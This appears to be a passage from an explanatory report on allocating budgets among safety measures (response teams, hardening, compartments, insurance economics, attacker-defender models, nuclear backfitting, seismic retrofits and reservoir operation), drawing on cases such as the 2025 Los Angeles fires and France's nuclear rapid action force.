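Neighbouring districts can reduce this cost by sharing teams. Two districts that each have three teams and a load of one turn away 6 per cent of their calls separately, but only 1.2 per cent if they pool their teams. Pooling helps because busy periods seldom coincide, as with the hospitals' common store of blood. If a storm raises the load in each district to five, the pooled teams still turn away 48 per cent of calls, only slightly less than the 53 per cent they would turn away separately.

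The formula assumes that calls arrive independently and that a refused call disappears. Both assumptions make it too optimistic for disasters, since a storm causes many calls at once and a fire that no crew attends keeps growing.

Some surges in demand are predictable. The crews in the New York experiment answered more than five times as many calls between 8 and 10 p.m. as between 6 and 8 a.m., yet the city kept the same number of fire companies on duty around the clock. RAND proposed several ways to match staffing to demand, but the firefighters' union blocked all of them.

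### The Los Angeles fires of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 several wildfires broke out around Los Angeles during a violent, dry windstorm. The two largest, the Palisades fire and the Eaton fire, started less than eight hours apart. Together they killed about 30 people and destroyed more than 16,000 buildings. The same wind drove all the fires, so crews could not finish with one before the next began. Anthony Marrone, the county's fire chief, said the county had been prepared for one or two major brush fires but not for four.

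The wind also grounded the aircraft that drop water. In Pacific Palisades, demand for water was four times normal for 15 hours. The three tanks that supplied the higher streets held about a million gallons each, and the last was empty by three in the morning. Hydrants on those streets ran dry while houses were still burning.

Forecasters had warned of the wind, so the city could have enlarged its force for the day, but its commanders did not keep the outgoing shift of roughly 1,000 firefighters on duty. More crews might have stopped the Palisades fire while it was small. In the wildfire model, however, extra crews stop a fire only if they raise the rate of clearing above the rate of growth, and nobody knows whether they would have done so in that wind.

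The harm from late warnings was more clearly avoidable. Western Altadena received its first evacuation order about nine hours after the Eaton fire started, and nearly all of the fire's deaths occurred there. A team that cannot stop an event can still move people out of the way, and in a fire this takes far fewer crews than surrounding it.

Federal investigators traced the Palisades fire to a smaller one that crews had apparently put out on 1 January. It had kept smouldering underground until the wind revived it. Having a crew watch the burned ground for a week would have cost far less than fighting the second fire, but a busy fire service is under pressure to release its crews for the next call.

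Thousands of firefighters came from elsewhere in the United States and from Canada and Mexico, but many took days to arrive. A team can work without a forecast of the particular event, but its size still depends on a forecast of how many will happen at once. Each American nuclear depot can supply four reactors because planners judged that no single event would affect more.

### Keeping a team ready

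EDF, which runs France's nuclear plants, created a larger permanent team called the Nuclear Rapid Action Force (FARN, from its French initials). It has a headquarters of 25 people and four regional bases of 70 people each (EDF, 2019). Four columns of 14 people are on call around the clock at an hour's notice, and new members train for three months (EDF, 2018). The force must start work at a damaged plant within 12 hours and be fully operational within 24. It began work in January 2013 but was not ready for the most demanding site until January 2016 (EDF, *Equipements de protection pour les intervenants de la Force d'Action Rapide*, 2023).

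It is expensive to maintain a force that may never face a nuclear accident. *EDF presents its rapid nuclear intervention force at the Civaux plant* (2012) put the initial cost at €250 million and the running cost at €50 million to €100 million a year, or roughly €0.9 million to €1.7 million for each of the 58 reactors then operating. The two American depots cost about $40 million each to set up and $4 million each a year to run, according to GlobeNewswire's *Nuclear Industry Opens Memphis Response Center to Enhance Plant Safety* (2014). Their combined running cost is about $80,000 a year for each of the 100 reactors that share them. The depots mostly provide machines, and their technicians normally do other work around the country. The French force also brings people who can relieve a plant's exhausted operators.

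Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large release of radioactive material would cost €200 billion and that the French force halves the chance of one. At €75 million a year, the force pays for itself if such releases would happen more than about once in 1,300 years without it. Engineers who calculate a much lower frequency would call the force wasteful. Hansson's defence of lifeboats applies here too, because mobile pumps can still work when the analysis of the reactor is wrong. Sharing a team also makes it easier to justify.

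Response teams lose their skills when they are idle, but busy teams are often unavailable. Some New York fire companies in the 1960s answered more than 8,000 alarms a year, nearly one an hour, and needed few drills to stay skilled. The French force has to rely mainly on training. Under the 2012 plan, its members would spend two weeks in every five on exercises and simulations and the rest working at nuclear plants, which also makes use of their time between emergencies. They sometimes get real practice in other kinds of emergency. EDF (2025) reports that ten members helped restore electricity in the French island territory of Mayotte after Cyclone Chido struck in December 2024.

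The French nuclear regulator, ASN, inspected the force in October 2024 and found it sound overall, but its *Lettre de suite de l'inspection des 16 et 21 octobre 2024* (2024) also describes several gaps. All the drums for carrying fuel to a flooded plant were away for repair because staff had damaged them by filling them with water during exercises. The software that tracks the force's readiness did not list the drums, so its weekly reports could not show that they were missing. Staff regularly unrolled the hoses to check their length but did not fill them with water under pressure, although the maintenance programme called for this every year. The force had lacked an on-call doctor for months. In six of the eight weeks before the inspection, it also had too few operations managers to cover its largest site, which has six reactors, if one of the columns could not get through.

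None of these faults would necessarily have stopped a response, since the force had other equipment and some spare staff, but several would have been hard to spot from a list of people and machines. The remedy, as for the standby pump that breaks without warning, is regular tests under realistic conditions. Tests can also wear out equipment, as they did with the drums, and EDF plans to keep separate sets for training and emergencies.

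### Shared teams and the incentive to prevent

A shared team is a public good, which benefits people whether or not they pay, so each owner is tempted to leave the cost to others. The American nuclear companies avoided this with contracts that divide the cost of common equipment among all the reactors.

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that the developers of the most advanced AI systems have not solved this problem. Their safety policies concentrate on prevention, such as tests and conditions for release, and neglect how developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and governments would act together if prevention failed. Mengesha argues that this happens because whoever invests in standby capacity bears the cost while the benefits spread across society. The paper proposes a registry in which all these organisations would state in advance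 what they would do in given scenarios, supported by regular exercises. A registry would be cheaper than a team and might serve some of the same purpose as DARPA's network of contacts. But it would have no crews to send, and Mengesha concedes that organisations may file plans they cannot or will not carry out. The paper argues by analogy with fields such as nuclear safety and does not measure how much anyone spends on response.

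A team can also weaken prevention. In an invented example, many warehouse owners share three fire teams. A fire costs $1 million if no team comes and $100,000 if one does. Each owner can cut the yearly chance of a fire from 2 per cent to 1 per cent by spending $3,000 a year on safer wiring. Without the teams, the wiring would save each owner $10,000 a year on average, so every owner should buy it. If a team were certain to come, it would save only $1,000 a year, less than it costs.

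If all the owners buy the wiring, the teams face a load of one and the average fire costs about $156,000, including the 6 per cent of fires that no team attends. The wiring then saves each owner only about $1,600 a year and costs $3,000, so each does better without it. If they all stop buying it, fires double, and the teams face a load of two and turn away 21 per cent of calls. The average fire then costs $289,000, and each owner loses about $5,800 a year, compared with $4,600 for fires and wiring together when everyone bought it. No owner gains by buying the wiring alone, because it would save $2,900 and cost $3,000. A fire code that makes the wiring compulsory would leave all of them better off.

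The example shows how the incentive could work but does not show how strong it is in practice. Teams can also encourage prevention. From the start, DARPA's computer team had the job of finding and repairing flaws, and over the years it moved further towards readiness and research. It learns about weaknesses from the attacks it handles and can pass this knowledge on to organisations that have not yet been attacked.

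The more serious risk is that designers come to depend on a team without holding it to the same standards as the equipment it replaces. EDF now counts some of the French force's tasks in the formal safety case for its reactors. ASN's inspectors found that the force's rules allowed a month to restore one of these, a means of cooling, when it was unavailable. But the operating rules for some of the reactors that relied on it required staff to begin shutting down within seven days. ASN asked EDF to make the deadlines consistent.

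## How the measures compare and how to divide a budget

EDF has to divide money between the pumps inside its reactors and the force that would bring more pumps from outside. Any owner who uses several of the six measures has to divide a budget in the same way.

| Measure | What the owner must know in advance | When the cost falls | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety factor | The kind of load and roughly its size | At construction | A different kind of load, or one far above the estimate |
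| Smaller or harder attack surface | The ways in, and which functions users need | At redesign, then in upkeep | A way in that nobody listed, or an attacker who goes elsewhere |
| Defence in depth | What could disable several barriers at once | At construction, then in testing | A common-cause failure |
| Compartments | How far the first damage may reach | At construction, then daily, because the parts cannot share reserves | Wider damage, or a forgotten link |
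| Resilience plan | Which functions matter most and what they depend on | Yearly for spares and exercises, then after the event | Losses nobody can restore, or steps nobody has practised |
| Response team | How many events may happen at once, and how fast damage grows | Every year | Too many calls, or damage that outruns the team |

The costs of a wall and a team fall at different times, so the owner can compare them by spreading the price of the wall over its life. At 3 per cent interest, a $10 million wall that lasts 50 years costs about $390,000 a year. The yearly costs are still not quite equivalent, because the owner can disband a team if the hazard turns out to be rarer than expected but cannot get back the money spent on a wall.

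### Making harm rarer or smaller

Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker introduced the terms self-protection and self-insurance in a 1972 article. In their model, a person with wealth w faces a loss L with probability p and can spend an amount e beforehand. Self-protection lowers p, and self-insurance lowers L. For self-protection, the person chooses e to maximise

p(e) × u(w − e − L) + (1 − p(e)) × u(w − e)

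where u(x) is the value the person places on having wealth x. For self-insurance, p stays fixed and L depends on e. A risk-averse person gains less from each extra dollar as wealth grows, so a dollar matters most after a loss. Economists still use the framework. Lindsey (2026), in *A model of adaptation to climate risks for transportation*, has travellers and firms choose self-protection and insurance while the government strengthens the infrastructure.

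More risk-averse people spend more on self-insurance, but Dionne and Eeckhoudt showed in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion* (1984 working paper, published as a journal article in 1985) that they do not necessarily spend more on self-protection.

An example in *The economics of self-protection* (Peter, 2024) shows why. A person has 200 and a 65 per cent chance of losing 100. Spending 30 cuts the chance to 35 per cent. The average outcome stays at 135 and the variance is unchanged, but the worst outcome falls from 100 to 70, because the person may spend the 30 and still lose 100. If the person's u is the logarithm of wealth, a common way to represent moderate risk aversion, the original gamble is worth a certain 127 to them and the gamble with protection only 125, so they turn down the protection.

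Now suppose that spending 30 instead reduces the loss from 100 to about 54. The average is again 135, but the outcomes are now 116 and 170, which are closer together than 100 and 200. The person values this gamble at 133 and accepts it, and any other risk-averse person would too.

The result is different when losses are rare. If the same person has a 5 per cent chance of losing 100, they would pay up to about 1.33 to cut it to 4 per cent, although this saves only 1 on average. Bruno Jullien, Bernard Salanié and François Salanié proved in 1999 that greater risk aversion raises self-protection when the loss is unlikely enough. Peter warns that the threshold depends on the preferences of the people compared, which makes the result hard to test. Still, a severe flood or a reactor accident is far less likely in any year than the loss in Peter's example, so caution probably favours both kinds of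 spending for most owners of ports and power plants.

Courbage's (2001) *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice* summarises Ehrlich and Becker's result that market insurance replaces self-insurance but may encourage self-protection. Suppose protection in Peter's example costs 29 instead of 30. The uninsured person still refuses it. With full insurance at a premium equal to the expected loss, buying protection lowers the premium from 65 to 35. The total cost is then a certain 64 instead of 65, so the person accepts. This works only if the insurer can check that the person bought the protection. Bourgeon and Picard found an exception to insurance replacing self-insurance. When losses come in several sizes, the two can encourage each other if self-insurance hardly changes the chances of the largest losses and the insurer's mark-up is high.

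Self-protection and self-insurance also reduce each other's value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a city has a 10 per cent yearly chance of a flood that costs 100. One department can halve the chance for 4 a year, and another can halve the damage for 4. Either measure alone saves 5, so each department can justify its own. Together they cost 8 and leave an expected loss of 2.5, a total of 10.5, which is more than the expected loss of 10 if the city does nothing. *National self-insurance and self-protection against adversity*, a study of how countries manage their security, also reports a tendency towards misallocation.

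### When the probabilities are unknown

In experiments that followed Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 article, many people preferred a bet with a known one-in-two chance of winning to a bet whose chance was either one in four or three in four, although the average chance was the same. Economists call this dislike of unknown probabilities ambiguity aversion. It differs from risk aversion, which is a dislike of variable outcomes.

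Alary, Gollier and Treich (2012), in *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection*, found that ambiguity aversion raises self-insurance but tends to lower self-protection. In their model, an ambiguity-averse owner acts as if a loss were more likely. For example, if the yearly chance of a loss is equally likely to be 2 or 8 per cent, an owner who does not mind ambiguity uses 5 per cent, and one who dislikes it uses a higher figure. Self-insurance reduces the size of a loss, so it is more attractive to an owner who treats a loss as more likely.

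Pessimism leads the owner to buy less self-protection when a measure removes one percentage point of risk whichever figure is right. Going from 8 to 7 per cent is worth as much as going from 2 to 1, so pessimism does not raise the benefit. It does raise the cost, because the owner thinks it more likely that they will pay for the measure and still suffer the loss, which is when they would miss the money most.

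This effect is small for rare events. Suppose the loss would make each remaining dollar twice as valuable to the owner. Raising the probability of loss from 5 to 8 per cent raises the average value of a dollar spent on protection from 1.05 to 1.08 times its value without the loss, so the owner's willingness to pay falls by less than 3 per cent.

Whether ambiguity aversion raises or lowers self-protection depends on how the measure works. Arthur Snow showed in 2011 that ambiguity aversion raises self-protection when a measure removes the same share of the risk under every view of how large the risk is. A barrier that stops 80 per cent of attempts removes 1.6 percentage points if the risk is 2 per cent and 6.4 if it is 8 per cent, so a pessimist values it more. Hardening often works roughly like this. Alary and colleagues accept Snow's result but note that it rests on a different assumption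 from theirs. They also found that ambiguity aversion reduces self-protection further when a measure widens the range of possible probabilities. A sea wall could do this if it stops most storms in a mild climate but waves often wash over it in a severe one. It might cut a 2 per cent risk to 0.5 but an 8 per cent risk only to 7.5.

Berger (2014), in *The Impact of Ambiguity Prudence on Insurance and Prevention*, replies that people usually pay for prevention well before the danger arrives, as when a young person takes up sport to avoid a heart attack in old age. When they pay, the loss hasn't yet made them poorer, so pessimism affects only the benefit of prevention and doesn't make the payment more painful. Berger concludes that ambiguity aversion then usually raises self-protection, provided that the measure doesn't increase the ambiguity and the owner's aversion to ambiguity doesn't grow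 as their prospects improve. He connects the second condition with "ambiguity prudence".

Berger's timing fits a wall or a raised plaza, which the owner pays for years before a storm. Alary and colleagues' model better fits yearly costs, such as guards' wages. Berger considers it implausible that effort would increase ambiguity, but the sea wall and any new, untested barrier suggest that it can.

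All these results concern what owners with particular preferences would choose. They do not show how much damage a measure prevents, which an owner has to work out separately. There is also little evidence about real people. Peter reports that an experiment by Carmela Di Mauro and Anna Maffioletti in the 1990s found only weak evidence that ambiguity changes how much people value protective measures.

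### A worked comparison

A simple example with invented numbers compares three of the measures by their average yearly cost. A harmful event has a 5 per cent chance of starting each year and costs 100 if nothing limits the damage. Each measure costs 1 a year.

Hardening stops 80 per cent of the kinds of event that the designers foresaw and has no effect on other kinds. Four compartments whose walls fail in one event in ten cut the average loss per event to 32.5, according to the formula for leaky walls. A response team cuts it to 44 if it arrives in time in four events out of five and then limits the loss to 30. Compartments and response teams both work as well on unforeseen events as on foreseen ones.

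If the designers foresaw every kind of event, hardening leaves a 1 per cent yearly chance of losing 100, an average loss of 1 a year, and the total is 2. If they foresaw only half of the events, hardening stops 40 per cent of all events and the total is 4. The table gives the totals for each purchase.

| Purchase | All events foreseen | Half of events foreseen | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
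| Nothing | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Hardening | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.375 |
| Compartments | 2.625 | 2.625 | 0.625 |
| Response team | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Hardening and compartments | 2.325 | 2.975 | 0.35 |

Regret is how much more a purchase costs than the cheapest one in the same column. Hardening has no regret if every event is foreseen, but a regret of 1.375 if only half are, because compartments would then cost that much less. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed the minimax regret rule in 1951, which is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is the combination of hardening and compartments, which is not the cheapest in either column but costs at most 0.35 more than the cheapest.

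Like info-gap robustness, the rule needs no probabilities, but an owner with even a rough idea of them can do without it. The totals vary linearly with the share of events foreseen, so it is easy to calculate where each purchase is cheapest. Compartments alone are cheapest when that share is below about 77 per cent, hardening alone when it is above about 88 per cent, and the two together in between. The owner therefore only has to judge which of these ranges the share falls in. The share will often be lower than the designers think, because an attacker who finds the hardened route closed can look for one the designers did not foresee. A system tuned to a list of events also has the fragility that Carlson and Doyle found in their optimised forests.

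The owner also has to be fairly sure that events are frequent enough to justify any spending. At a probability of 1 per cent a year, doing nothing costs 1 on average and every measure itself costs at least that much, so doing nothing is cheapest. Even when every event is foreseen, hardening is worth its cost only if the probability is above 1.25 per cent, compartments only above about 1.5 per cent, and the team only above about 1.8 per cent.

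A weakness of minimax regret is that the choice depends on which cases the owner considers possible, however unlikely they are. If the owner adds the 1 per cent case to the possibilities, the pair's largest regret rises to about 1.2, because the owner would have spent 2 a year to avoid an average loss of 1. Compartments alone then have the smallest maximum regret, 0.625.

The choice can also depend on an option that the owner rejects. Suppose a supplier offers a device with a total cost of 5 if every event is foreseen and 2 if half are. The device has a regret of 3 in the first column, so the owner turns it down. But including it raises the pair's regret in the second column to 0.975, while the largest regret for compartments is still 0.625, so an owner following the rule would now choose compartments. Many decision theorists regard this as irrational. An owner who uses the rule should at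 least check whether the answer changes when plausible cases and options are added or removed.

### Halving the risk at each layer

The measures in the example cost the same. When costs differ and harm has to pass several stages, an owner needs a way to compare spending at each stage. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, offer one for the most extreme case, events that might kill everybody. They describe three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets some people survive and recover. The chance that a given danger causes extinction is then

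p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the danger gets past prevention, g the chance that the resulting catastrophe becomes global, and e the chance that a global catastrophe leads to extinction. Halving any of the three halves p, so the useful comparison is how many times the available money could halve each factor, not how many percentage points it could remove.

If c is 20 per cent, g is 50 per cent and e is 1 per cent, the chance of extinction is 1 in 1,000. Cutting c by half a percentage point lowers that chance by 2.5 per cent, while the same cut to e halves it.

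Cotton-Barratt and colleagues apply the rule to a large asteroid. An impact would be a global disaster almost immediately, so g is close to 1 and nobody could do much to reduce it. The money should go to finding and deflecting asteroids and to securing food supplies for the survivors.

The rule also explains when to divide a budget among the layers. Suppose, with invented costs, that the first halving costs 1 for prevention (c), 3 for response (g) and 5 for resilience (e), and that each further halving in a layer costs twice the previous one. With a budget of 3, the best plan is to halve c twice (1 + 2) and spend nothing on the other layers. A budget of 15 covers three halvings of c, one of g and one of e (1 + 2 + 4 + 3 + 5). These cut the risk to 1/32 of its original level, compared with 1/16 if all the money went to prevention. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend spending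 on all three layers only when the budget is fairly large.

They also note that the method does not show how to divide money between different dangers and does not account for interactions between layers. For example, travel restrictions in a pandemic might slow the disease's spread but also delay research on a treatment.

Halving one factor doesn't always halve the chance of extinction, because the factors can interact. Suppose half of all catastrophes are mild ones that never become global, and 40 per cent of the rest become global, so that g is 20 per cent. A preventive measure that stops only the mild ones halves c. But g doubles to 40 per cent, because only severe catastrophes remain, and the chance of extinction stays the same. Halving c halves that chance only if the measure stops mild and severe catastrophes in equal proportion.

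Some conditions weaken every layer at once, such as poor cooperation between governments after a war. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call these risk factors and think it an open question whether spending to reduce them does more good than spending on a particular danger. Their small-scale example is the deadliest accident in aviation history, the collision of two airliners on a runway at Tenerife in 1977. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted aircraft to Tenerife, and the congestion forced pilots to taxi along the runway, which removed the usual separation between taxiing and departing aircraft.

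Someone who wants to reduce all harm, not only the chance of extinction, has reason to favour the earlier layers. Halving c halves the expected deaths from all catastrophes, including those that never become global, while halving e halves only the expected deaths in the final stage. Suppose, with invented figures, that c and g are each 10 per cent and e is 1 per cent. A local catastrophe kills a million people, a global one kills a further billion, and extinction kills the remaining 7 billion. Halving c would save an expected 5.4 million lives, halving g 5.35 million, and halving e only 350,000.

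The answer depends on how much worse extinction is than the deaths of everybody alive. If extinction also counts as the loss of a trillion future lives, halving e saves an expected 50 million lives and halving c about 55 million, so the three layers are nearly equal again. Most owners of ports and warehouses don't face that question. For them every loss counts, so a given proportional cut is worth most at the earliest stage. This favors self-protection only if the cut costs about the same there as at later stages. Early measures such as hardening also depend most on having foreseen the event.

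### When the attacker moves second

An attacker will respond to the way an owner divides a budget. Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School in California built a model of this in three stages, which Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, call defender-attacker-defender. The defender first chooses which parts of a system to harden. The attacker then sees the defences and chooses the attack that does the most damage. Finally, the defender runs what is left of the system at the lowest possible cost, for example by sending electricity along other lines. The problem is to find

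the defence that minimises (the attack that maximises (the way of operating that minimises the cost))

To solve it, one works from the inside out, starting with the best way to operate after each possible attack.

An example with invented numbers shows why the last stage matters. Town A uses 10 megawatts and has one power line. Town B uses 16 megawatts and has two lines, each able to carry its whole supply. An attacker can cut any two lines. With no defences, the worst attack cuts both of B's lines and leaves 16 megawatts of demand unmet. Suppose the defender can harden two lines. Hardening the two lines cut in that attack, the natural choice, still lets the attacker cut A's line and leave 10 megawatts unmet. Hardening A's line and one of B's leaves no demand unmet, because operators can supply all of B through its hardened line.

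A response measure can substitute for some of the hardening. If the defender hardens only one of B's lines but has 10 megawatts of mobile generators, the towns again lose nothing. The defender can then compare the price of the generators with the price of hardening A's line.

Brown and colleagues solved the same kind of problem for a hypothetical test grid with 69 power lines. The attacker could cut four lines and the defender could protect eight. Unmet demand cost $1,000 per megawatt-hour.

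| Defence | Cost per hour after the worst attack |
|---|---|
| None | $915,023 |
| The four lines in the worst attack on the undefended grid, then the best four others | $538,192 |
| The best eight lines | $421,028 |

The best defence protected only two of the four lines that an attacker would have cut on the undefended grid. Protecting all four first, as many planners might, made the worst attack almost 28 per cent more costly than it was under the best defence. Brown and colleagues criticise ranked lists of important assets for the same reason. A town with one bomb-disposal truck should station it near the centre, but a town with two should probably put them in two quite different places, rather than leave the first at the centre and add another.

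They used a simpler model, without the first stage, to compare defences for part of the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve in Louisiana. With no protection, destroying the two storage sites would stop all output. If the owner protected a backbone of core components, an attacker would have to destroy at least seven others to cut output by half. Protecting everything within ten miles of each storage site would preserve three quarters of capacity, whatever else the attacker destroyed.

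The model assumes the attacker knows the system perfectly and a hardened part cannot fail. Brown and colleagues defend the first assumption as prudent, since a less informed attacker can do no more harm than the model predicts. They also found that student teams could often learn enough from public sources to plan a devastating attack. The second assumption is optimistic, and an owner could relax it by giving each hardened part some chance of failing in the model.

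Assuming that the attacker knows everything also ignores the value of surprise. In a related model of the border near Yuma, Arizona, visible patrols and sensors raised the chance of catching an intruder from 4 per cent to at most 11 per cent, while hidden sensors and surprise roadblocks raised it to 60 per cent. Brown and colleagues expected intruders to learn about the hidden measures eventually.

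The defender also has to guess the number of attacks, which the model treats as fixed. Brown and colleagues suggest trying a range of numbers. In 2006 they could not yet solve the three-stage problem for a full-sized grid. Some of them later worked on better methods, and the Center for Infrastructure Defense's *Peer-Reviewed Research* lists a 2011 paper on the subject. The model does not suit storms because it assumes an attacker who chooses targets.

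### Substitute measures

All these calculations require an estimate of how much each measure reduces the harm. Owners without one can use a measurable substitute, such as the amount of radiation a shield absorbs. Gutfraind adds these substitutes to the objectives and compares designs on all the objectives at once. In his example, the designers of an uncrewed spacecraft want both cargo space and protection from solar flares.

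Suppose there are four designs, with invented figures.

| Design | Cargo space (cubic metres) | Radiation stopped |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50% |
| B | 95 | 80% |
| C | 90 | 75% |
| D | 80 | 85% |

The designers can reject C, because B is better on both measures. Moving from A to B gives up 5 cubic metres and stops another 30 per cent of the radiation, while moving from B to D gives up 15 and stops only another 5 per cent. One rule of thumb Gutfraind mentions is to choose the "knee", the point after which further gains require giving up much more, which here is B.

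The knee shows where shielding becomes expensive but not whether the spacecraft needs it. If flares are rare and the electronics are sturdy, A may be the better design. Substitutes also have no common scale, so the method cannot show whether to spend the next million dollars on shielding or on testing the software. Owners may neglect things that are hard to measure, such as whether staff would report a mistake. The method is more useful for choosing within a single measure, such as among shields or among pumps, than for dividing a budget between measures.

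To choose between measures, Gutfraind suggests first asking how bad failure would be, how much money there is, and whether anyone wants to cause harm. He also describes a grid that auditors use, with a row for each danger and a column for each measure. The owner marks which measures control which dangers, then looks for the cheapest set that covers every row. The grid makes uncovered dangers easy to spot. But it doesn't distinguish strong barriers from weak ones, and the cheapest set will tend to cover each danger only once, which leaves no defence in depth. An owner could require at least two measures for the dangers with the worst consequences.

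### Evidence on returns

*Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2005), a study by the National Institute of Building Sciences, estimated that mitigation grants from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency between 1993 and 2003 saved society about $4 for every dollar spent, with about $5 saved for floods and $1.50 for earthquakes. A later edition put the average saving from federal grants at $6 per dollar.

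*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared US government spending with later disaster damage and with election results. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending after a disaster but not for preparedness spending, which gives politicians a reason to spend too little before the event.

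These estimates support spending more on preparedness in the United States, but they are a poor guide to how much more. The building institute's figures rest largely on modeled estimates of avoided damage. Healy and Malhotra used actual damage, but the government did not distribute the money at random. If more of it went to places that had just suffered a disaster, some of the later drop in damage might have happened anyway, because an unusually bad period is usually followed by a milder one.

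An average return also does not measure the return on the next dollar. In the worked comparison, with every event foreseen, compartments alone save 3.375 per unit spent, but they save only 0.675, less than they cost, if the owner has already hardened the system. The returns depend heavily on the assumptions. Hardening returns 4 per unit spent if every event is foreseen, 2 if half are, and 0.8 if every event is foreseen but the yearly probability is 1 per cent.

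Cassidy Shreve and Ilan Kelman reviewed cost-benefit studies of disaster risk reduction in *Does mitigation save?* (2014). Many of the studies found that reducing risk was worth the cost, but Shreve and Kelman criticized the studies for often failing to test how much their results depended on the assumptions, how long the benefits would last, or whether the measures had harmful side effects.

The $15 figure also doesn't show that relief is a poor use of money, because Healy and Malhotra measured damage prevented, and relief mostly helps people after the damage is done. Its benefits, such as shelter, medical care and a quicker return to work, don't appear in a count of damaged property. A better comparison would measure how much suffering a dollar prevents when spent before the event and how much it relieves when spent afterwards. It would also include relief that arrives early enough to stop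 further losses, such as a response team.

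## When only part of the system can be redesigned

An owner can spend a budget only on what they can change, which may be a small part of what they depend on. A hospital can face all four of the usual obstacles. Its building may date from 1970, and patients cannot move out during rebuilding. Other people own much of what it needs. Mentges and colleagues call health care a "system of systems", because treating an emergency patient takes working power, roads and telephones as well as a hospital. If the hospital stands on a flood plain, its safety also depends on a river that nobody designed. And its managers may not know how all its parts are linked, such as which machines rely on the same piece of software.

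An owner who cannot control a river can sometimes move away from it. After the Mississippi flooded Valmeyer, Illinois, in 1993, many of its roughly 900 residents rebuilt the village on a bluff about two miles away. Few owners do this, because it means abandoning nearly everything they have built. Most stay where they are and strengthen the old system, run it differently, or try to influence the people who control the rest of the system.

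### Required changes to existing reactors

When engineers learn something new about accidents, regulators have to decide whether the owners of existing plants must act on it. The eCFR's *§ 50.109 Backfitting* sets the US rule for nuclear reactors, which covers changes to procedures and organisation as well as equipment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission may normally require a change only if it would substantially increase the protection of the public and that increase justifies the cost, including the cost of shutting the plant down for the work. A change that adds little protection therefore fails the test even if it is cheap.

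Suppose, with invented numbers, that a valve prevents $1 million of expected harm a year. Installing it costs $5 million in a new reactor but $15 million in an existing one, because workers have to cut through finished walls and the owner loses electricity sales. Ignoring interest, the valve is worth installing in an existing reactor with 30 years left to run but not in one with 10. The older reactor is no safer in any given year, but the valve would prevent only $10 million of expected harm before the reactor closes.

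The cost test does not apply when a change is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, when the NRC redefines what counts as adequate, or when a plant does not comply with its licence or the rules. Costs may still influence which of several adequate methods the NRC prescribes, although owners are usually free to choose their own. The exceptions matter because a federal appeals court found that an earlier version of the rule broke the Atomic Energy Act by allowing costs to count, as ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987) records. The NRC rewrote the rule in 1988, and the same court upheld the new version in 1989.

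The choice of category can decide the outcome. After the Fukushima accident, the NRC classed some plans as necessary for adequate protection, so they did not have to pass the cost test. These plans led the industry to set up its depots of portable equipment. NRC staff also proposed filters for the containment vents of reactors like those at Fukushima. The calculated benefits did not cover the cost, and the staff argued partly on grounds of defence in depth. The commissioners ordered stronger vents in 2013 and dropped the filters in 2015.

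A change can pass the cost test without a full set of numbers. In a list of its decisions, the NRC classed part of a 2011 emergency planning rule as a cost-justified improvement for qualitative reasons. Better emergency plans reduce the public's exposure to radiation but do not make core damage less likely, so the usual measure of reactor risk does not reflect this benefit.

According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, a rule the NRC proposed in July 2026 would stop it from ordering changes to a certified design for new plants merely to make reactors more alike. The proposal would also let renewed licences run for 40 years instead of 20. If the NRC counted the extra years in its cost test, more safety improvements to old reactors would pass.

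### Strengthening California's brick buildings

In 1986 California required about 365 cities and counties in its most dangerous earthquake zone to list their unreinforced masonry buildings, most of them old brick buildings without steel in the walls. Each local government also had to adopt a programme to reduce the danger, but could decide what the programme contained. In 2006 the California Seismic Safety Commission reported that owners had strengthened or demolished about 70 per cent of roughly 26,000 such buildings. The share was close to 90 per cent where strengthening was compulsory and less than a third where it was voluntary.

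Paso Robles had a compulsory strengthening programme, but its deadline was still years away when an earthquake struck in 2003. Two women died when an unstrengthened brick building from 1892 partly collapsed. The town's few strengthened brick buildings suffered no major damage. That is encouraging, but a handful of buildings in one moderate earthquake cannot show how much strengthening helps in general.

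The February 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, was a harder test of strengthened brick buildings. Jason Ingham and Michael Griffith surveyed the city's brick buildings and found that those strengthened to the standard for new buildings did well, while those strengthened to less than a third of that standard did no better than unstrengthened ones. Most of the people killed by falling brickwork were in the street or in vehicles. Owners pay to strengthen their buildings, but many of the people this protects are strangers, which helps to explain why voluntary programmes achieved so little.

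### Running a reservoir differently

Rebuilding a dam is slow and expensive, but its operators can change when they release water. Their manuals usually rely on observed conditions, such as rain that has already fallen, so operators keep part of the reservoir empty throughout the wet season to be ready for a storm. In *forecast-informed reservoir operation*, they store more water and release the extra when forecasters predict heavy rain.

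The amount of extra water they can safely hold is

extra storage = safe rate of release × reliable warning time

Suppose, with invented numbers, that operators can release 5 million cubic metres a day without flooding anyone downstream and that forecasts are reliable three days ahead. They can hold an extra 15 million cubic metres and still release it before a forecast storm arrives. If they release it and the storm does not come, they lose water that the old manual would not have let them keep. If a storm comes without warning, the reservoir has 15 million cubic metres less room than under the old manual.

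Wilson, Hughes and colleagues (2025), in *A Proactive Approach for Short-Term Reservoir Operations*, report that the method increased storage at Lake Mendocino in northern California by 19 per cent after one winter. A follow-up assessment of four uses of forecasts there also found better management of flood risk. But Lake Mendocino is a favourable place for the method because much of the region's heavy rain comes from atmospheric rivers, long bands of moist air, which forecasters predict better than the thunderstorms of the Midwest. Wilson and colleagues warn that a bad forecast can leave operators worse off than no forecast.

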